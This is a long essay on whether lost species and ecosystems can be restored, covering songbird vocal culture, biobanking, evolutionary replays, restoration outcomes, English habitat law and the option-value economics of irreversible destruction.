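Some of what makes a species distinctive is learned, and it can disappear while the genes survive. This is happening to the regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird with perhaps 300 left in the wild. Young males learn to sing from older males, but the birds are now spread so thinly that many never meet a suitable teacher. Ross Crates and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, found that 27% of the males they studied sang songs that differed from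 the norm for their region, and that 12% sang no regent honeyeater song at all and copied other species instead. Males with unusual songs were less likely to find a mate or to nest.

Crates and others worked with Taronga Zoo in Sydney to teach captive male regent honeyeaters the wild song, using recordings and wild-born tutors. Within three years, the share of young males that learned it rose from none to about two-fifths. By then the full song seemed to have disappeared from the wild. Restoring it depended on the recordings and tutors, because the birds learn the song and nobody could have recovered it from their DNA.

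Some learned behaviour can be recovered after it is lost. Brett Jesmer and colleagues (2018), in *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?*, found that few bighorn sheep migrated when people moved them to unfamiliar land, but herds that stayed for decades learned to follow the fresh spring plants up the mountains. The sheep could work out a good route again because it depended on the mountains, which were still there. But a honeyeater population that had to invent its own song would almost certainly end up with a different one, because many other songs would have worked just as well.

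Novak said that if scientists make a proxy close enough to the lost species, evolution will probably bring it closer than they could. This is plausible for a trait like thick fur in a cold place, if the old habitat still exists. It is much less plausible for traits that had little effect on survival, or that depended on a chance event thousands of years ago, because nothing in the habitat would select for them.

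### Species that nobody sampled

Most species that are dying out now probably leave neither bones, as the dodo did, nor recordings, as the honeyeater did. Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated in *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* (2011) that there are about 8.7 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells. Taxonomists have named roughly 2 million. Stuart Pimm and colleagues estimated in *The biodiversity of species and their rates of extinction* (2014) that the current extinction rate is about 100 per million species per year.

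Together these figures imply about 870 extinctions a year. If named and unnamed species are equally at risk, about 670 of those species have no name. The share could be higher, because undiscovered species tend to live in small areas and so are easier to wipe out. But both starting figures are very uncertain. Biologists have documented only about 900 extinctions since 1500, roughly what this calculation implies for a single year, and some think the estimated rate is too high.

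The evidence is better for birds, which people have studied more closely than almost any other animals. Rob Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, estimated that about 1,430 bird species have died out since the late Pleistocene. They worked from known fossils and historical records, and adjusted for how thoroughly people had searched each island. More than half of these birds, by their estimate, left no trace that anyone has found, and the share is surely higher for extinct beetles and worms.

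Even a named species may have left very little. A beetle might be known from one pinned specimen, and a 100-letter stretch of DNA in such a specimen has a half-life of about 15 years. Soil preserves some DNA from species that left no bones. Dalén and colleagues mention that sediment from northern Greenland contained DNA from an animal like a mastodon, an extinct relative of elephants, although nobody has found its fossils there. Researchers could recognise it because they knew its relatives. They are less likely to recognise an unknown beetle from a few short fragments in warm soil, and they could hardly rebuild it.

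Even a mature civilisation couldn't bring back a beetle that left no record, and it wouldn't know the beetle had existed. It could fill an empty forest with new beetles, perhaps with more kinds than the forest had before, which could satisfy people who think variety is what matters.

### What a freezer can keep

Biobanks store material while a species is still alive, so they avoid most of the damage that makes ancient DNA hard to work with. In June 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service and Colossal's charitable foundation announced a plan to biobank more than 2,300 threatened and endangered species. Phelan (2026) reports in *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* that they intend to freeze DNA, tissues and reproductive cells, and to publish a free reference genome for each species. Colossal has not said whether it might try to make money from the frozen material.

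A frozen cell line keeps far more than a published genome does. It has the whole sequence, including the stretches that are hard to read, with the chromosomes in the right order, and the cells can grow again. In 2020, scientists produced a clone, Elizabeth Ann, from the frozen cells of Willa, a black-footed ferret that died in 1988. Willa's genes had disappeared from the living population, which descended from only seven other ferrets. A second clone from the same cells, Antonia, had young in 2024. Like the cloned ibex, both clones got a little of their DNA from the domestic animals that supplied the eggs.

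However, cells from one animal preserve, on average, only half of a population's genetic variation, as usually measured by how often two copies of a gene differ. A random sample of n animals preserves an average of 1 − 1/(2n), so ten animals keep 95% and fifty keep 99%. Rare variants are easier to miss. If a variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene, ten animals have only an 18% chance of including it, and fifty have a 63% chance. A cell bank could therefore list the Devils Hole pupfish as safe after freezing cells from one fish, even though about half of the species' genetic variation would be lost if the others died.

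Freezing works better for some groups than for others. Mammal skin cells grow well in a dish, but scientists have less experience growing cells from most invertebrates. Many plants are easier, because a dry seed contains a whole embryo. But *Seed banking not an option for many threatened plants* (Wyse, Dickie and Willis, 2018) estimated that 36% of critically endangered plants have seeds that don't survive drying, so ordinary seed banks can't store them.

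Besides cells, biobanks could store frozen droppings, which would preserve some of an animal's gut microbes, and recordings of its calls. This would probably add little cost. Recordings would not replace living adults as teachers, but Taronga Zoo's honeyeaters learned their songs partly from recordings.

The greater limit is that the American plan covers only species that officials have already listed. Even if it succeeds completely, it will cover 2,300 species, less than 0.03% of Mora's estimate of 8.7 million. Benford's frozen rainforest samples would include some of the species that nobody has named, but they would be mixed together, and whoever thawed them would have only the insects' bodies to show how they had lived.

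## Whether nature or restoration would produce the same ecosystem again

The dodo evolved on Mauritius from pigeons that had reached the island. If evolution tends to produce the same forms whenever conditions are right, something very like a lost species might evolve again without human help, and it would matter less that the original left no record, such as a stored genome.

### Replaying the tape

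In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He expected a very different living world, and doubted "that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again". Simon Conway Morris, whose work on early fossils features prominently in Gould's book, disagrees because he thinks there are only so many good ways for an organism to live, and that natural selection leads to them again and again. Sabre-toothed predators evolved at least three times in the order that includes cats and dogs, and again in two other groups of mammals. In *Evolution* (2010), he adds that bacteria and archaea, two very different groups of microbes, evolved rotating tails independently.

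Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould sometimes described his thought experiment as restarting from exactly the same conditions and sometimes as restarting with a small change to them. The second version is closer to what happens after an extinction, because a replacement would have to evolve in a world that has already changed.

Examples alone can't settle the dispute. Conway Morris has a long list of forms that evolved repeatedly, but elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the platypus each evolved only once. Nobody knows how many predators could have benefited from sabre teeth but never evolved them, so the lists don't show how likely a form is to evolve again. New Zealand is a difficult case for Conway Morris because its wildlife is unlike anywhere else's. It had no native land mammals except bats, and it ended up with moas, flightless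 wrens, giant snails and a bat that scurries on the ground.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same result. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, woodpeckers with a hammering beak and a long tongue, and the aye-aye with chisel-like teeth and a long, flexible finger. Someone who only wanted the grubs removed could accept either animal, but an aye-aye would not replace woodpeckers for someone who valued woodpeckers themselves.

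Blount and colleagues do find one fairly consistent pattern, in which close relatives in similar conditions tend to evolve in similar ways and distant relatives do so less often. A lost species is therefore more likely to have a natural substitute if close relatives survive, and in that case its loss is also small by measures of distinctness.

### The bacteria that began to eat citrate

Biologists can run small versions of Gould's experiment with bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor and kept them in identical flasks. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can later revive.

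Much of what followed supports Conway Morris. All 12 populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. They often acquired mutations in the same genes, though rarely identical ones. After 2,000 generations, researchers moved bacteria from each population to a different sugar, maltose. At first some coped much better than others, but after another 1,000 generations they were nearly equal.

The flasks also contain citrate, about 12 molecules of it for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists have used this inability to help define the species. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations could do it, although each had gone through billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, a few cells in one population could. Their descendants took over most of the flask, and the population grew several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and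 colleagues observed in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that it was still the only population with the ability thirty years into the experiment.

In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) considered two explanations for the change. It may have come from one extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or the population may first have needed earlier mutations that made it possible. To decide between them, he and his colleagues revived cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again.

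| Experiment | Replays | Replays that produced citrate users | Earliest starting point that produced any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the original, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | Generation 30,500 |
| Cells left on citrate plates for 59 days | 340 | 5 | Generation 32,000 |
| More cells left on citrate plates for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | Generation 20,000 |

Of these replays, 852 began with cells from before generation 20,000, and none produced a citrate user. If the chance had been the same for cells from every generation, three or four of the 17 successes should have come from this group. In Blount's own test, which combined the three experiments, the probability that chance alone would produce such a strong tendency towards later generations was less than 1 in 10,000. History had made the change possible, but it remained rare even in the later cells, happening about once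 for every 1.5 trillion cells in each generation.

So if an accident had destroyed that one flask and its frozen samples, the other 11 would have been unlikely to replace what was lost. But Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, describes how other scientists got *E. coli* to use citrate much sooner by changing the conditions. Blount and colleagues reply that this took prolonged and intense selection. The two results are compatible, because people may be able to produce a trait deliberately even if it is very unlikely to evolve when nobody is aiming for it. The replays are therefore good evidence that nature might not replace something, but much weaker evidence that a technologically mature civilisation couldn't.

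### A rail that lost flight twice

Aldabra, a coral atoll north-west of Madagascar, is home to the last flightless rail in the Indian Ocean. In *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails*, Hume and Martill examined two wing bones from rails that lived there before the sea covered the whole atoll, probably more than 120,000 years ago. The bones are almost identical to those of today's birds, so these rails were already flightless and must have drowned with everything else on land. A piece of leg bone from about 100,000 years ago, after the atoll re-emerged, also seems to come from a flightless rail. The best explanation is that flying rails from Madagascar colonised Aldabra at least twice and lost the ability to fly each time.

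The evidence is only three bones, but it is hard to see how a flightless rail could have returned to Aldabra unless flying rails recolonised the atoll and lost flight again. This is probably the best case for hoping that nature will replace what people destroy, but it depended on flying rails surviving on Madagascar and on Aldabra still having no ground predators. The atoll's own petrel, its duck and a small horned crocodile disappeared in the same flood and never returned.

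The same bird may have evolved twice on Aldabra if species are kinds, but not if they are lineages, because the second flightless population didn't descend from the first. *New research into flightlessness in the Aldabra rail* (University of Kent, 2020) reports an argument that today's rail is distinct enough from its flying relatives to be its own species. If so, the earlier rails that drowned may have been another species, now extinct even though a very similar bird lives on Aldabra.

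The Devils Hole pupfish might be easier to imitate than the rail. The pupfish has a large head and lacks the pelvic fins that most fish have. Sean Lema and Gabrielle Nevitt (2006) gave young pupfish from the nearby Amargosa River a drug that blocks thyroid hormone. The fish kept unusually large heads, and some never grew pelvic fins. Related fish put into the cavern might therefore come to look like the original fish quickly, perhaps before evolving at all. They would restore the cavern fish's appearance but not its separate ancestry.

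### How long evolution would take

Replacing a whole fauna takes much longer than losing one ability, as the rails did. *The macroevolutionary impact of recent and imminent mammal extinctions on Madagascar* (Michielsen, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) uses the family tree of the island's mammals to estimate how often species naturally arrived, split in two or died out. It then calculates how long these processes would take to restore the number of species.

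Madagascar had about 250 species of land mammal when people settled there, and has since lost at least 30. Returning to the original number of species would take about 1.6 million years for bats and 2.9 million for other mammals. If the species now under threat also died out, returning to today's number would take 2.9 million years for bats and 23 million for other mammals. Bats would recover faster partly because they can fly to the island. They made 28 of the 33 successful colonisations that Michielsen and colleagues count.

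These estimates concern the number of species, regardless of which species they are. Of the 128 threatened mammals, 104 are lemurs. If rodents and tenrecs, which are small insect-eating mammals, split into enough new species to fill the gap, the island would count as fully recovered without any lemurs. The 23 million years are therefore a minimum for lemurs to return, and they might never evolve again.

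Matt Davis and colleagues (2018) made a similar estimate for all mammals, but measured phylogenetic diversity instead of counting species. National Geographic reports they found that if extinctions continue at the current rate for another 50 years, mammals will need three to five million years to recover today's diversity, and five to seven million to recover the diversity they had before humans. According to Discover's *Mammals Are Going Extinct so Fast*, stopping extinctions immediately could reduce the recovery time to less than 500,000 years.

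That last figure is surprisingly short for evolution because a branch gets longer for as long as its species survives. If all of the roughly 5,500 living mammal species survive for another half a million years, they add about 2.75 billion years of branch length. The branches of A, B and C totalled 22 million years, which fell to 12 million when C was lost. If A and B survive for another five million years, each branch grows by five million and the total returns to 22 million, even if nothing like C evolves.

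### What rebuilt ecosystems lack

If an ecosystem's species still exist somewhere, people can try to restore it by reshaping the ground, sowing seeds and releasing animals, without waiting for evolution. There are now enough restoration projects to compare their results with intact ecosystems.

Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues (2012), in *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems*, combined data from 621 wetland sites around the world. Even a century after restoration, biological structure (mostly the plants) was on average 26% below that of comparable intact wetlands, and measures of chemical processes (especially soil carbon storage) were 23% below. Sites recovered faster if they were in warm climates, had rivers or tides flowing through them, or covered more than 100 hectares. Others recovered very slowly or turned into a different type of wetland.

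The figures are averages of things that ecologists can measure, and nobody has shown that a wetland with 77% of the usual carbon has 77% of the usual value. A restored marsh might store carbon very well but lack the one plant that made the old marsh worth keeping. A site may also have been poorer than its intact neighbours before it was damaged, and comparing it with them would then make restoration look worse than it is.

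Other ecosystems show similar gaps. In *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (2017), Moreno-Mateos and different colleagues used 3,035 plots to estimate what is missing while an ecosystem recovers. In a typical year of recovery, there were 46–51% fewer organisms than in undamaged places, and species diversity was 27–33% lower. A mining company that promised to eventually repair all the damage would still owe something for the losses during recovery.

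*Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Holly Jones and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 400 studies of recovery from logging, farming, oil spills and other damage. Ecosystems usually improved but rarely recovered completely. On average, active restoration worked no faster and no better than just ending the cause of the damage. This is a reason to doubt that more effort always leads to more recovery. Restoration may still help, though, since restorers may tend to work on the places that were recovering worst.

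The answer depends greatly on what is measured. Lourens Poorter and colleagues (2021) studied tropical forests growing back at 77 sites, mostly on old farmland. They estimated that soil would take less than ten years to reach 90% of its level in old forest, the number of species a few decades, and the mix of species more than 120 years. For most of that time, a regrowing forest could have about as many tree species as an old forest, but they would often be different species.

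### Soils, partners and order of arrival

Soil doesn't always recover so fast. Jean-Luc Dupouey and colleagues (2002) studied a forest in north-eastern France that had grown over Roman farms. Nearly 2,000 years after the farmers left, the most intensively farmed soil was still richer in nutrients, and different plants grew there. It also had more plant species than the rest of the forest, so anyone judging by variety would call this lasting change an improvement.

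Peat is even harder to replace. It builds up at around a millimetre a year, so three metres take about 3,000 years to form. Moving peat from another bog would only transfer the loss to that bog.

Poor soil can make a restoration project fail even when everything else seems right. In the 1980s, California's highway agency had to create salt marsh on San Diego Bay for an endangered bird, the light-footed clapper rail, which nests in tall cordgrass. *Tracking Wetland Restoration* (Joy Zedler and John Callaway, 1999) reports that the planted cordgrass stayed too short for the rails because the sandy soil held too little nitrogen. Fertiliser made the cordgrass taller, but only while people kept adding it.

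A species may also depend on another that nobody thought to restore. Britain's large blue butterfly died out in 1979, although conservationists had protected its sites for decades. Its caterpillars live in ants' nests and eat the grubs. The biologist Jeremy Thomas found that they do well only with one species of red ant, which needs warm, closely grazed turf, so fencing out livestock had helped to kill the butterfly off. Once land managers knew this, they brought back grazing and released large blues from Sweden, with lasting success. It was possible to provide the ants, but finding out that they mattered took years of watching living butterflies, which nobody could have done if the species had been extinct everywhere.

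Even with the right species and soil, the order in which species arrive can change the resulting ecosystem. Tadashi Fukami and colleagues (2010) gave wood-rotting fungi identical pieces of wood and changed only which species got a head start. The number of species in the wood ended up differing by as much as threefold, and so did the rate of decay. Early arrivals can use up food or space, or alter conditions for later species.

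A restorer could copy the order in which species originally arrived if anyone knew what it was. For a bog that began forming after the last ice age, pollen in the peat reveals some of that order, but hardly anything about the insects and fungi. Much of the difficulty is therefore missing information, as with a decayed genome.

Restoration is easiest where much of the old ecosystem survives next to the site and can supply what the planners left out. Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature*, imagines a restored area that has become a wildlife corridor between two protected wildernesses. Even if one agreed with Elliot that this area was worth less than untouched land, it would be strange to think it could be torn up and rebuilt at will, because the neighbouring areas would by then depend on it.

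### Offsetting in practice

These results are a problem for developers who promise to replace what they destroy. Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies of "no net loss" policies around the world and found that the studies reported success for only about a third of the policies and projects. Most of the successes involved wetlands, and most studies measured the area of habitat instead of what lived there. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues think such policies probably speed up the loss of wetland functions, because wetlands recover so slowly.

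In 2021, zu Ermgassen and another group examined developments in six English council areas that had adopted net gain early. Biodiversity increased on paper, but the developments reduced the area of green habitat by 34% and relied on promises that smaller areas would be in better condition years later. O'Neill's complaint that people care about particular places would apply even if developers kept every promise, and it isn't clear that anyone will check whether they do.

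England's official score takes about 3.5% off the remaining value of a promised habitat for each year it needs to mature, but the deduction stops growing after a little over 30 years, when it reaches 68%. If it kept growing, a developer who destroyed a hectare of woodland that took 400 years to mature would have to plant about 1.5 million hectares. That is more than all the woodland in England, so in practice planting can't make up for the loss.

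### Where the law stops accepting substitutes

England's National Planning Policy Framework, as revised in December 2024, defines an irreplaceable habitat as one that would be "technically very difficult" to restore or replace, or would take a very long time. Planners should consider the habitat's age, uniqueness, rarity and diversity of species. They should refuse any development that would destroy or damage it unless there are "wholly exceptional reasons" and a suitable plan for compensation. One example of such reasons is a major infrastructure project whose public benefit clearly outweighs the loss.

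The government's list of irreplaceable habitats for net gain also includes limestone pavement, lowland fen, some kinds of salt marsh, and ancient and veteran trees. A developer who destroys a listed habitat has to agree on special compensation with the planning authority.

The general test is therefore how difficult something is to replace. Age counts because old things take a long time to replace. Coastal dunes are on the list, but Elliot could not use the definition to object to a company that really could rebuild them quickly and well.

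In England, ancient woodland is land that has been wooded continuously since at least 1600, so no wood planted today can ever qualify, however good it becomes. Being ancient woodland is therefore what Bradford calls an unreinstantiable property. The category even includes ancient sites where foresters have felled the old trees and planted conifers, since the soil and some of the plants and fungi may survive. Government advice says that nobody can move an ancient woodland ecosystem to another site, both because conditions there would be different and because the result would no longer be ancient woodland. A good enough engineer might overcome the difference in conditions, but could not give the new site the history that the definition requires.

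Officials may use the date only as a convenient sign of old soil and slow-growing plants. If so, they would have no objection in principle to a perfect copy, although the rule as written would exclude one.

The preamble to the World Heritage Convention of 1972 calls the world's heritage "unique and irreplaceable", but being irreplaceable isn't enough for a site to be listed. It must have "outstanding universal value", meaning that it is exceptional enough to matter to all humanity, now and in the future. A fen with the world's only population of an unremarkable beetle would probably not qualify. Natural sites can qualify for their beauty, as records of the Earth's history, for their ecological and evolutionary processes, or as habitats for threatened species. Only the criterion on the Earth's history is plainly about the past, though the one on ecological and evolutionary processes often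 depends on it. The list includes Aldabra, where the flightless rail is one of the attractions.

World Heritage rules are stricter about the origins of buildings than of wildlife. Cultural sites have to be authentic, and the World Heritage Committee accepts reconstructions only in exceptional cases. One is the Old Town of Warsaw, which Poles rebuilt after German forces had destroyed most of it. Natural sites have to be reasonably intact, but they don't have to pass a separate test of authenticity.

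In 1994 the World Heritage Committee listed a desert reserve in Oman largely because of its Arabian oryx. Hunters had wiped out the wild oryx by 1972, and the herd in the reserve descended from animals bred in captivity, but the committee never counted that against the reserve. In 2007 the reserve became the first site removed from the World Heritage List, after poaching had cut the herd to about 65 and Oman had decided to shrink the reserve by 90%.

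## What to do while future technology is uncertain

Oman could still restore the reserve's old boundaries and release more captive-bred oryx. Many decisions about land and wildlife are harder to undo, and the people making them don't know what later generations will be able to rebuild. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, and their main advice is that it is often better to keep something until its value is known. But they mostly assumed that destruction was final, and the advice may change if technology could one day reverse it.

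### Two kinds of irreversible harm

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) distinguishes two meanings of an irreversible loss. One is that the loss removes an option. Once a company has felled an old forest, nobody can decide to keep it, however valuable it turns out to have been. It can therefore be worth paying to keep the choice open, much as investors pay for the right to buy shares later at a fixed price.

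Or they may mean that nothing else is valuable in the way the lost thing was. People don't value tigers the way they value money, so they would find it odd to hear that a large enough payment had made up for losing them. Sunstein thinks extinction is the best example of this kind of loss, and climate change the best example of a lost option.

How much to pay to keep an option open can be calculated from the probabilities and the stakes. Sunstein offers no such formula for losses that differ in kind from any other, and asks only that people bear in mind what kind of thing they are trading away. He doesn't think such things are priceless, since people will pay only so much to see their friends. Irreversibility alone doesn't make a loss serious either. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible, but nobody wants a special policy to prevent it.

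### The value of waiting

The economics of lost options began with papers published in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered a redwood forest that the authorities could either keep for hikers or open to loggers. They argued that while the forest's value is uncertain, the expected benefits of felling it "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry discussed a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

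Suppose that destroying an area yields 5 units of value now and 5 later, while keeping it yields nothing now. Later, people will learn whether the area is worth 40 units (probability 0.2) or nothing (probability 0.8).

| Decision now | Value now | Later, if the area is valuable | Later, if it is not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Commit to keeping it | 0 | 40 | 0 | 8 |
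| Keep it until people know | 0 | 40 | 5 | 12 |

A planner who considered only the first two choices would destroy the area. Keeping it until people know whether it is valuable is better than either choice, because they can still destroy it if it turns out to be worthless.

The gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more is the quasi-option value. In this case the formula is:

Quasi-option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

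K is what the area will yield later if people keep it, D is what it will yield later if they destroy it then, and E is the probability-weighted average. In the first term, people choose after learning K, so they get 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 on average. In the second, they must choose beforehand and can get at most 8 on average, so waiting to find out adds 4. The difference can never be negative, because people can ignore what they learn.

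Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains how to use this figure. Destroying the area now is worth 2 more than committing to keep it, but waiting adds 4, so people should wait. Sometimes people must also add to the 4 the benefit of being able to destroy the area later without having learned anything, but here that benefit is zero because destroying it later would yield only 5. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term more narrowly, as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments. By that definition it is 12 − 10 = 2, and people should still wait.

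According to Sunstein, Fisher later named three conditions for an argument of this kind:

- The future costs and benefits are uncertain.
- Time is likely to reduce the uncertainty.
- At least one of the choices is irreversible.

Even when all three hold, waiting can be a mistake. If the chance that the area is valuable were 0.1 instead of 0.2, keeping it until people knew whether it was valuable would be worth 8.5, while destroying it would still be worth 10. In this example, waiting is best only if the chance is above about 0.14. Above 0.25, committing to keep the area would be better than destroying it even if nobody would ever find out.

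The OECD stresses that quasi-option value measures the benefit of a better way of deciding. It isn't an extra kind of value that a forest has, like beauty or timber, so a conservationist who has already calculated that waiting is worth 12 can't add another 4 for the option.

Quasi-option value, the value of keeping the chance to learn more, may be large. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) made a partly hypothetical calculation for the habitat of a perennial wild relative of maize found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They put the expected future benefits of developing the habitat at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at only $0.76 billion, yet the chance to learn more was still worth $328 million. Development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that much. A study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD found that quasi-option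 value justified keeping more forest, but that it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

### When sunk costs favour delay

Conservation can also be irreversible, because the money spent on it may be a sunk cost. When it is, the possibility of learning more is a reason to delay spending.

Suppose a breeding centre for a rare frog would cost 6, which can't be recouped. There is an even chance that the frogs will recover without it. If they won't, the centre will bring a benefit of 20. Building it now is worth 0.5 × 20 − 6 = 4. Waiting to see whether the frogs need it is worth 0.5 × (20 − 6) = 7, provided it isn't then too late. But if frogs that needed the centre had more than a 43% chance of dying out before it opened, it would be better to build now. At Devils Hole, the managers had their tank before the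 earthquakes. If they had waited until only about 20 wild fish were left, they might not have had time to build and stock one.

Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* points out that sunk costs often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. So uncertainty favours avoiding whichever mistake would be harder to undo, and for the last population of a species that will usually be failing to conserve it.

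Another argument for delay is that later generations will probably be richer and know more. The economist Thomas Schelling thought it made no sense for poorer people today to pay for the problems of richer people tomorrow. Sunstein replies that waiting may leave those people with fewer choices. He gives the example of endangered species, which even a rich society can't save once they are extinct.

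Keeping options open also has a drawback, because later officials could choose to destroy the area. If they would sell it to developers whatever they learned, keeping it now would yield only the later payoff of 5. Sunstein compares such cases to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he didn't trust his own future choices. A permanent nature reserve similarly protects the area from a bad later decision, but officials lose the benefit of deciding when they know more.

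### Krutilla on natural wonders

In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), the economist John Krutilla argued that technology would strengthen the case for conservation. He reasoned that new techniques let people make more goods from the same resources, but don't produce more natural wonders like the Grand Canyon. As people get richer, they also tend to want more time in wild places. Manufactured goods therefore become cheaper relative to natural wonders. He added that many people are glad to know that wilderness exists, even if they would be appalled to be in it.

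This affects how to compare a dam with the valley it would flood. Suppose the dam would save 100 a year compared with other sources of power, and the valley is worth 50 a year to visitors. If better power stations reduce the dam's advantage by 3% a year while the valley's value grows by 3%, the valley will be worth more per year than the dam within 12 years. Flooding it could be a mistake even though the dam starts out worth twice as much. Krutilla and Fisher later made a much more careful comparison of this kind for Hells Canyon, on the border of Idaho and Oregon.

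Krutilla assumed that technology couldn't produce natural wonders the way it produces cars. He thought it improbable that anyone would ever replicate the great landforms or resurrect extinct species, and he also doubted that replicas would be worth as much as the originals. Someone could reject the first doubt and still accept the second. If people could manufacture canyons, copies would become cheap like other manufactured goods, but anything that depended on a canyon's real history would stay just as scarce.

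### If people could rebuild the area

Two numbers represent Krutilla's two doubts. Let q be the probability that, if the area turns out to have been valuable, later people will be able and willing to rebuild it. Let f be the share of the original 40 that they could recover. Rebuilding costs 10, and people also give up the 5 that the developed land would later have provided.

Destroying the area still yields 5 now and normally 5 later. But with probability 0.2 × q, people will want to rebuild it and will manage to, which improves the outcome by 40f − 15. The expected value of destroying it is therefore:

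10 + 0.2 × q × (40f − 15) = 10 + q(8f − 3)

Keeping the area until people know is still worth 12, so destroying it is worth more only if q(8f − 3) is more than 2. The table shows how high q has to be for this, both when rebuilding costs 10 and when it is free.

| Recoverable share (f) | q needed if rebuilding costs 10 | q needed if rebuilding is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
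| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | No q is enough | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | No q is enough | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | No q is enough | No q is enough |

If the copy would be perfect, a chance of just over 40% that people could rebuild the area is enough to justify destroying it. If the copy would recover 70% of the value, the chance has to be more than 77%. If it would recover less than 62.5%, people should keep the area even if they are certain that they could rebuild it. When rebuilding is free, that limit falls to 37.5%.

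The share of value that depends on history matters so much because it limits f. *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* places revived organisms on a scale, from one that does the same job as the lost species to one indistinguishable from it in genes, form or ecological role. Better technology moves the result towards the indistinguishable end, and can also raise q and lower the cost. But if 40% of the area's value comes from its past, f can't rise above 0.6, however good the technology becomes.

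Two people could therefore agree about the technology and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both think there is a 90% chance that people will be able to make a physically perfect copy of the area at a cost of 10. If one of them thinks history is irrelevant, that person will value destroying the area at 14.5 and choose that over waiting. If the other thinks history accounts for 40% of the area's value, that person will value destroying it at about 11.6 and keep it.

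### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that people find out what the area was worth even if they have destroyed it. Fisher and Hanemann similarly assume that what people learn about a place doesn't depend on whether they develop it. They argue that research on wild species reveals their value, while development doesn't. But researchers need something to study. If biologists can learn about the area only while it exists, then after destroying it people would have to decide whether to rebuild it without knowing what it was worth. They would pay 10, give up 5, and expect at most 8 in return, so they would never rebuild. Waiting would then be better whatever q and f were. This applies to most species that nobody has sampled.

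The model also leaves out delay. If rebuilding recovers 80% of the area's value but comes after a quarter of the benefits have been lost, f is only 0.6, and even certain success isn't enough to justify destruction. Discounting later benefits could reverse this conclusion. If they counted for less than about 70% of present ones, destruction would be better than waiting, even with no hope of rebuilding.

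Because q covers willingness as well as ability, it may be fairly low. The earlier example of a mature civilisation that might not want to rebuild gave a 40% chance of rebuilding, which only just breaks even in this model, assuming a perfect copy.

More importantly, the rule ignores that officials make thousands of these decisions, whose outcomes may all depend on the same technology. If q is 0.5 and f is 1, destroying each area looks slightly better than keeping it, so a planner following the rule would destroy them all. If the technology then failed to arrive, people would lose all the valuable areas together. Keeping many of them would be a sensible precaution, even though each separate calculation favoured destruction.

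The model also treats all value as an amount. If f is 0.7, the missing 30% is a loss of 12 units, and any other gain of 12 units would make up for it. Bradford would deny this when the missing value is irreplaceable. The model could include her reasons for cherishing the thing itself only as an extra weight on keeping the area, and it provides no way to set that weight.

### Uncertainty about values

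Most people aren't sure how much history matters. A natural response is to treat this like uncertainty about technology and average over the possibilities. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this approach, at least when it is possible to compare how much is at stake under different moral views.

Suppose q is 0.5 and a planner is unsure whether history doesn't matter, in which case a copy would recover all of the area's value, or whether half of that value is historical, so that f is 0.5. Destruction is worth 12.5 on the first view and 10.5 on the second, while waiting is worth 12 on both. Waiting has the higher expected value if the planner gives the historical view a probability of more than one in four. The planner can therefore have good reason to wait even if they think the historical view is probably wrong.

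How attractive that is depends on what the sceptic about history believes. The calculation assumes that the original is worth 40 on both views and that they differ about the copy. A sceptic might instead agree that the copy is worth 20 but say that the original was never worth more than that. Waiting would then be worth only 8 on the sceptic's view, while destruction would be worth 10.5 on both views. In that case, the planner should wait only if the historical view is more than 62.5% likely to be right.

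Both versions describe someone who thinks that history adds nothing. Biology can't settle which version we should use, and philosophy may not be able to either. Defenders of species should therefore be careful when arguing that even a small chance of their being right is enough. That argument works much better against people who value the copy highly than against people who never valued the original much.

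Another possibility is to wait for moral knowledge as well as scientific knowledge. Later generations may understand better whether origins matter, and if they decide that origins don't, they can still build on the dunes. But waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. The OECD makes this point about scientific ignorance, and it applies equally to ethics, where philosophers have long argued about forgeries without agreeing.

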